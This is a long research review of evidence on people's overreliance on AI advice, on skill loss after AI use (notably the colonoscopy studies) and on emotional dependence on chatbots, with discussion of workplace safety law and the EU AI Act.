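Most experiments with working professionals involve doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The researchers did not plant any errors in the system's answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, though some of that gain may come from having a second look. The physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

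In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the system's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The convincing sources were not assigned at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Even so, checking the sources, which most firms would tell staff to do, did not protect these physicians.

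People trained to evaluate AI output can still rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The trial measures the effect of the errors, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

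Experience reduces overreliance on AI but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

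Whether professionals gain overall from AI depends on the tool and the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether samples were above or below a 25% threshold. The AI led them to change a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The paper reports automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, in 7% of the 560 assisted assessments. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more improvements than losses across 5,264 assisted readings, including 477 in which pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one.

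Some trials suggest that doctors use AI too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. Presumably some of the doctors ignored good advice from GPT-4.

Evidence from real clinics is rarer and somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

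### What people say about their own checking

The main evidence for office work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, in which 319 knowledge workers gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and workers who were more confident in their own skills reported more.

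The survey covers real tasks with real consequences, which the puzzle experiments don't. It can show when people feel they need to check and when they don't bother. But nobody compared the AI's output with a correct answer, so a worker who reported little critical thinking may have been accepting good work. It's also unclear whether trust in the AI reduces checking or people trust it more for easy tasks that need little checking anyway. All the respondents used AI at least once a week, so the survey can't compare them with people who rarely use it.

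People are also poor judges of whether they rely too much on AI. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, quotes a trainee doctor as saying, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." That may be true, but three others recalled cases in which the AI's output might have swayed them strongly. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when using a chatbot, even though it was wrong half the time. The insurance office would learn more by re-examining fifty approved claims than by asking its handlers whether they check the assistant's letters, because their answers would mostly reflect what they intend to do.

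### Remedies and what they cost

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most remedies into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the AI is. An employer can do the first by requiring staff to answer before they see the AI's answer. The physicians in the dermatology study all did this and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Requiring a first answer also takes time. If a letter takes ten minutes to write and two to check, a handler who must write one before seeing the assistant's draft spends 12 minutes, two more than without the assistant. Asking only for a quick decision to pay or refuse would take much less time.

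*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest why. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. It is reasonable to rely on an answer that a source appears to support, but doing so still misleads people about 7% of the time.

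Displaying the AI's certainty has a similar weakness. Suppose ten of 100 letters contain an error, and the assistant marks 20 letters as uncertain, including eight of the ten with errors. A handler who checks only those 20 can catch most of the errors in a fifth of the time. But the two unmarked letters with errors probably get less scrutiny than they would have without the display. If the assistant's certainty has little to do with whether it is right, the display makes people less careful without helping them find errors.

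In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed its correct answers slightly more often. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies, but it has limits:

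| Correct answers | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available but wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

People tried harder on everything, so when the chatbot was wrong, they still did much worse than they could have alone. Immediate feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. An office could plant a few known errors in the assistant's drafts and tell handlers whether they caught them, if it could reliably stop those letters from going out.

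Changing an AI's interface may make people more likely to follow its correct advice without helping them catch its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with one design and 77.4% with another, but there was no detectable difference in how often they caught the AI's errors.

### Do better models make reliance rational?

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice, and this argument gets stronger as models improve. Their experiments used GPT-4o, and the dermatology physicians saw answers from Llama 4 Scout, both of which newer models have long since overtaken. In Chanda and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 with access to sources answered 93.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Physicians working alone managed 70.8% on a sample from the same collection, so most of them would have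 done better by simply accepting its answers. (On open-ended questions from case reports published after its training, GPT-5 scored 80.5%.)

The usual explanation is that people stop looking for errors when they seldom find any. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced automation bias to how people divide their attention and found that they skip checks most under heavy mental load. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may partly explain why they missed so many errors.

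The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that better models do more harm. Suppose the assistant is right about 90 letters in 100 and the handler catches half the errors, so five get through. A better assistant is right about 99, but the handler gets bored and catches only one error in ten. Customers then receive an average of 0.9 wrong letters per 100 instead of five, even though the handler's checking is much less effective.

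At two minutes a letter, the handler also spends 40 minutes checking for each error caught with the first assistant and more than 33 hours with the better one. An employer might reasonably stop checking routine letters and concentrate on those where a mistake would be serious. On this view, a handler relies too much on the assistant when they skip a check that would have been worth the time, given how likely an error is and how serious it would be.

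The gain can disappear if the employer raises the quota because the assistant is better. With six times as many letters, about 5.4 errors get through, slightly more than before. The calculation is also correct only if handlers can still recognise an error when they look for one, and they may be unable to if their skills have declined.

### How a wrong decision could become a safety problem

Safety law barely covers a claims handler's mistake that costs only the insurer money. In the medical experiments, mistakes usually endanger the patient, who is protected mainly by other rules.

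Safety law applies most easily to overreliance when a mistake can cause an accident, such as when a mechanic believes an AI assistant's wrong answer about whether a machine is switched off. None of the experiments involved machinery, but they are useful evidence here because employers often count on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, and trained people in these studies missed many of them. An employer that knows this can't treat human review as a dependable safeguard without testing it.

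The other route is the strain of supervising AI. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 US workers for the consulting firm BCG and linked constant monitoring of AI to mental fatigue, errors and plans to resign. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) says 14% of AI users reported such fatigue, with the highest risk among people who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents. The survey can't show that AI caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also use more AI. Langer and Kluge raise the same doubt about a study of 6,729 healthcare workers in which frequent AI users had a higher risk of burnout.

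Still, the burden of supervising AI fits existing safety law better than overreliance does. Langer and Kluge describe people having to answer for AI output they can barely trace, which is close to job strain. An assessor could record this burden without deciding whether anyone trusts the AI too much.

The two routes can conflict. Accepting every draft is easy for a handler, while checking them all may be exhausting. If the insurer requires more checking without lowering the quota, it reduces overreliance but adds to the strain. Langer and Kluge suggest that a heavy workload can make people use AI more and question it less, so a lower quota might help with both problems.

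### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU has written automation bias into product regulation, not workplace safety law. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output.

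The requirement does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws.

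Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too heavily on providers, when a system's design and the context of its use both contribute to automation bias. A provider can display a warning, but the employer decides how long a handler has to act on it. They also expect the duty to promote awareness to be difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but cannot easily tell whether anyone keeps it in mind. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its limits, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

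Article 14 is more definite about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether two people verified a match much more easily than what someone was thinking.

Article 14 would probably not apply to the insurance office's assistant, because summarising policies and drafting letters are not in themselves high-risk uses under the Act. If the insurer also used the assistant to rank job applicants or evaluate its handlers, the oversight rules would apply to that use, but the handlers' reliance on its letters would still be left to the employer's own risk assessment.

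## What is the evidence that AI use erodes skills?

Error rates while AI is in use are weak evidence of whether people are losing skills, because a claims handler can send out correct letters all year and still lose the ability to write one without AI. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where one study found that unaided performance fell after doctors began using AI, but a later study found no lasting change. More trials have examined learning. People often learn less when AI does the work for them, but in other trials they learned more when AI acted as a tutor. Safety law can apply when losing a skill endangers someone or makes the job a strain, but it rarely protects the skill itself.

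### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

Suppose the insurance office switches its AI assistant off for a day, and several people can't write a reasoned refusal letter. An experienced handler has probably lost the skill, and a recent trainee may never have acquired it. The office may also no longer need the skill, because the assistant is nearly always available and a specialist handles the rest. A test can show whether the handler and the trainee have the skill, but whether they should have it depends on how the office organises the work.

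Only a test without AI, given before and after a period of AI use, can show that someone has lost a skill. If the assistant is available during the test, the result reflects its ability as well as the user's. A single test at the end can't distinguish someone who lost the skill from someone who never had it. Comparing different kinds of work is also misleading. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show the effect of AI.

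A comparison group helps too. In this invented example, handlers write ten letters unaided, and an examiner scores them out of 100:

| Handlers | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Did not use it | 79 | 75 | −4 |

Both groups got worse, perhaps because the company's policies became more complicated. The best estimate of the assistant's effect is therefore a loss of 6 points, not 10. The estimate would be more reliable if the office had assigned the assistant at random, since the handlers who volunteered for it may already have been struggling.

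### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

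The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years' experience.

This design meets most of the requirements, because it tests the same doctors without AI before and after they started using it. But it has no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

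The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, considers this an important gap.

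Some of the fall may be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest detection rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points.

The examinations with AI provide another clue. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that the same thing may have happened in earlier trials, making AI look more helpful than it is. But a group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower both rates without any deskilling. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.)

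Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a problem of attention, which might recover much faster than a forgotten skill. Until it did, patients would be no better off than if the skill had been lost, though doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

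### What happened in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) compared 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

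| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. If both studies are right, AI may make doctors less attentive while they are used to having it, and this effect may fade after the AI is removed.

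The Norwegian results are reassuring but don't rule out some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case it would be unlikely to erode their skills. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months separated the first and last phases, and improvement from ordinary practice during that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

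Pedersen and colleagues have a similar doubt about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal".

The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, found the colonoscopy studies inconsistent. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. The evidence so far justifies checking whether doctors still perform well without AI, but it doesn't establish that they get worse.

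### Learning less when AI does the work

Trainees have no earlier performance from which to measure a decline, so researchers compare what people learn with and without AI. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

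The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. Both researchers were working at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so this is not a result their employer would have hoped for.

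How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns. In three of them, including handing the whole task to the AI, average quiz scores were between 24% and 39%. In the other three, where people asked conceptual questions or had the AI explain its code, scores were between 65% and 86%. But there were only 26 users, or about four per pattern. They also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with a few weeks' practice.

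*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a similar result from a larger trial in Turkish high schools. The researchers gave some of nearly a thousand students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. After losing access, students who had used an ordinary chat version did 17% worse than students who had never had access. A version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

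### Learning more when AI teaches

In November 2026, a much larger trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using the tools either immediately or at least a term later. On exams taken without AI, students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in classes still waiting for them, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

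Li and colleagues contrast this with the negative results of earlier trials, including the Turkish one and *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at a university. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but they did not compare the instructors' tools with a standard one. Students in the waiting classes could presumably also use ChatGPT on their own. Their trial therefore shows that a well-designed tool is better than whatever students were doing already, but not whether students would learn more with no AI at all.

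Two more studies from September 2026 reported favourable results for AI tutors. *StudentBench* found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, English pupils who revised science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the AI group, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

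In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research on AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their repository met their standard for strong causal evidence. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects.

One study in the review shows how the harm might arise outside an experiment. After ChatGPT's release, students on an online mathematics platform spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. They then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. This evidence is useful because nobody told the students to use AI, and the graph problems serve as a rough comparison group.

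The review also found mixed evidence for making people try first. In one trial, students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that withheld the answer and offered hints. Two others found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI, or from offering help when they seemed to be stuck instead of waiting for them to ask. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most promising results when an AI tutor was part of a system that made pupils answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

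For an insurance office, this suggests that having trainees use the assistant to draft all their letters is risky, and that having it explain policy exclusions might help them. The office would have to check the results itself, because most of the 52 studies involved students, whose teachers want them to learn, while an office wants the letters finished. The follow-ups that showed lasting gains came three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last longer than that.

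The same gap exists in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It names these doctors' later performance without AI as the priority for research.

### Is a lost skill a health harm?

A handler who can no longer write a refusal letter isn't ill. The phrase "functional capacity" in American law comes from a provision on toxic materials and physical agents, so it may not cover her loss, even though the wording seems to fit. Safety law usually covers a lost skill only if someone can show the consequences of losing it.

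The most direct route is through Section 5(3) of Germany's Occupational Safety and Health Act, which lists "inadequate qualification and instruction of employees" among the things that can give rise to a hazard. But the Act protects safety and health, so an assessor has to connect the missing skill to a possible injury or illness. The connection is easy to make when a chemical plant operator has forgotten how to shut the plant down by hand.

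Whether the claims handler is still qualified depends on what her employer expects of her. If she only has to forward letters, she doesn't need to be able to write one. But many employers respond to worries about AI by promising that a person checks everything. She then needs the fading skill for her job, because she has to know what a good refusal letter looks like to notice a bad one. If she no longer knows this and is still responsible for mistakes, the assessor can record inadequate qualification as a source of psychological load. The assessor can do the same if the AI assistant breaks down and she has to write forty letters a day without it.

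German works councils also have a right that doesn't depend on health. Section 97(2) of the Works Constitution Act gives them co-determination over training when the employer changes people's work so much that their skills are no longer sufficient. This suits a handler who has to learn to supervise an AI assistant, but it fits deskilling less well, because the handler's skills were sufficient when the assistant arrived and faded afterwards.

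Danger to other people is the strongest reason to act in medicine. If doctors miss adenomas because AI has made them less attentive, some patients may develop cancers that an earlier examination would have prevented. The German Act protects employees, so patients have to rely mainly on medical law. Australia's model safety law also requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people's health and safety at risk. A hospital there would have good reason to compare its doctors' detection rates with and without AI, which takes little work if it already records the results. The Polish study is enough to justify that comparison, but it would be weak support for an order to stop using AI.

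The last route is the effect on the worker. Someone who can't do the job without the assistant has less say in how to do it, and low control is one of the two components of job strain. She may also lose part of her professional identity if colleagues who used to bring her their difficult refusals now ask the assistant. Either could contribute to depression, which safety law does cover. But the colonoscopy studies measured detection and the programming trial measured knowledge, and none of them measured illness. An assessor who used this route would have to rely on both an unproven link between AI and lost control and a link between job strain and illness that researchers still dispute.

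### Is this just technical progress?

New tools have always made some skills unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin mention factory robots and accounting software, which moved people from doing the work to supervising it. On this view, a handler who can no longer draft letters is like an accountant who can no longer add long columns of figures by hand, a loss nobody would expect a safety inspector to prevent.

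van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this argument in a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title. They call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, doctors can spend less effort watching for them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They compare this with calculators and autopilots. In their opinion, it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need for times when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

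A rough calculation suggests that patients can benefit overall from AI that erodes unaided skill, if it is used often enough. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points compared with unaided examinations. Suppose their suspicion is correct and AI had already lowered unaided detection by 6 points in those trials. Detection would then be 2.1 points higher than before AI when the software is on, and 6 points lower when it is off. Patients as a group would benefit only if the software were on for more than about 74% of examinations, because 0.74 × 2.1 is about the same as 0.26 × 6. A hospital that uses AI almost all the time would therefore detect more than before AI even if deskilling were real, while one that uses it on alternate days, as a trial might, would detect less.

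AI doesn't always improve detection either. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the software.

The calculator comparison is also weaker for AI that makes mistakes. An accountant can trust a calculator without being able to add by hand, but a handler has to understand refusal letters to catch the assistant's errors. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would need most to supervise AI. Relying on AI leaves people worse off if they lose the ability to check its work before it becomes reliable enough not to need checking. As AI improves, this objection weakens for routine letters, but it remains strong where a rare mistake could kill someone.

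Insurers also have an incentive to cut training. An insurer that stops teaching trainees to write letters saves money now, and although it may need experts for disputed cases in ten years, it can hope to hire them from a competitor. If every insurer reasons this way, there will be no experts to hire. That is a good argument for policy on training but a poor reason for a safety inspector to act, because the shortage would harm the industry and its customers more than the health of any handler.

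Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI, and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. In the insurance office, drafting letters without AI for an hour a week would take 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Keeping and scoring those letters would also give the office the before-and-after record that most of the research lacks, provided the office started before the handlers' skills had declined.

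## What is the evidence on emotional dependence, and why have lawmakers acted on it?

A claims handler who has become attached to her office's AI assistant may still write excellent letters and have lost no skill, so checking her work or testing her without AI would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to ask how she feels and how much time she spends with other people. Trials suggest that friendlier chatbots increase attachment and that regular use can make people slightly lonelier, but some found benefits, and few took place at work. California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots despite this mixed evidence. Several deaths probably influenced legislators more than the trials did, and most of the duties in these laws make sense even if chatbots rarely make anyone dependent.

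### Why hours of use don't measure dependence

Suppose one handler uses the assistant for six hours a day to meet a quota, and wouldn't miss it if it were gone. Another talks to it for ten minutes every evening and can't sleep when it is unavailable. Someone checking usage logs would flag the first handler, but only the second is emotionally dependent.

Researchers therefore use questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The study used separate scales for compulsive use, loneliness and contact with other people, because loneliness and attachment to a chatbot can each occur without the other.

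Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, borrowed addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together in a healthy friendship, so wanting more conversations with an AI while enjoying them less is a warning sign. Each week, the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended. On the last day, they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% of those who had taken part for a month did. However, people can say goodbye just to be polite, and participants also did so fairly often with the coldest version of the AI.

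Habit is also a poor sign of dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

No agreed score separates dependence from ordinary fondness, so estimates of how common dependence is vary widely. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of developing dependence in 23.0% of their participants, while OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show heightened attachment. Kirk and colleagues sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell over the month. If both had moved at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each group, so the 23.0% is weak evidence on its own. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative.

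### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

Fang's team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

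The version published in March 2025 reported several differences between the groups. For example, people who spoke to the chatbot were less dependent at the end than people who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. But the researchers had adjusted these results for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which depended partly on the group. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who types for six minutes is unusually keen for the text group, while someone who speaks to the engaging voice for six minutes is about average, so comparing the two undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

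A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It keeps the other main result, that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group. According to the March version, they were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and compulsive use.

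The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this second result is a correlation. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted longer conversations. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but can't account for events during the month, such as the end of a relationship. Loneliness also fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

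The lack of differences between the groups is only mildly reassuring. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 out of 5, and over the month people used the chatbot for about five minutes a day. A month of such short conversations is a weak test of what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for hours.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same three kinds of conversation. In the group with personal topics, 43.1% of conversations involved emotional support, compared with 9.6% in the group that could discuss anything. Receiving this support changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Coming to prefer AI for some personal conversations is a plausible first step towards dependence, but many people could stop there.

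### Trials with stronger comparisons

Kirk and colleagues used a better test of whether a chatbot's behaviour creates attachment. They altered an AI model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder in precise steps, then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Compared with cold versions, warm ones increased sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less, though this result was barely statistically significant. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model and weaker with an extremely warm one, which some people found off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that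 produced the most attachment, so an ordinary assistant may be closer to that level of warmth than its makers intended.

However, the warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. The trial is good evidence that design affects attachment, but it doesn't show that this attachment made people ill.

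Two large trials from 2026 found that AI use affects loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those assigned to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant but ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

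Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away. Their trial is the closest to office use, because 84.4% of its 625 American participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, and software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, a small change that few people would notice. The two-week group also saw more people in person. General well-being and mood did not change significantly.

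The reduction in loneliness was slightly larger two weeks after the experiment ended, although 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the other group. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the researchers had recruited people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Some may have expected to feel better without it.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but the amount of time they normally spent with it made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. If the finding holds up, an employer that caps daily minutes may be restricting the wrong thing. In the two-week group, 7.7% of comments about social life mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI.

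### Why other studies find that chatbots help

Some experiments have found that AI reduces loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to an AI companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a well-being app called Flourish became less lonely over a semester, and did so faster than students without it.

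These results don't necessarily contradict the French trial. The first study measured loneliness right after one conversation, and a pleasant conversation can cheer someone up for an evening even if a month of them leaves less time for friends. Flourish was built to improve well-being, while the French participants used whatever AI tool they liked. The French researchers also told people to have personal conversations they might not have wanted, so their trial is weaker evidence about someone who turns to AI on a bad day because nobody else is awake.

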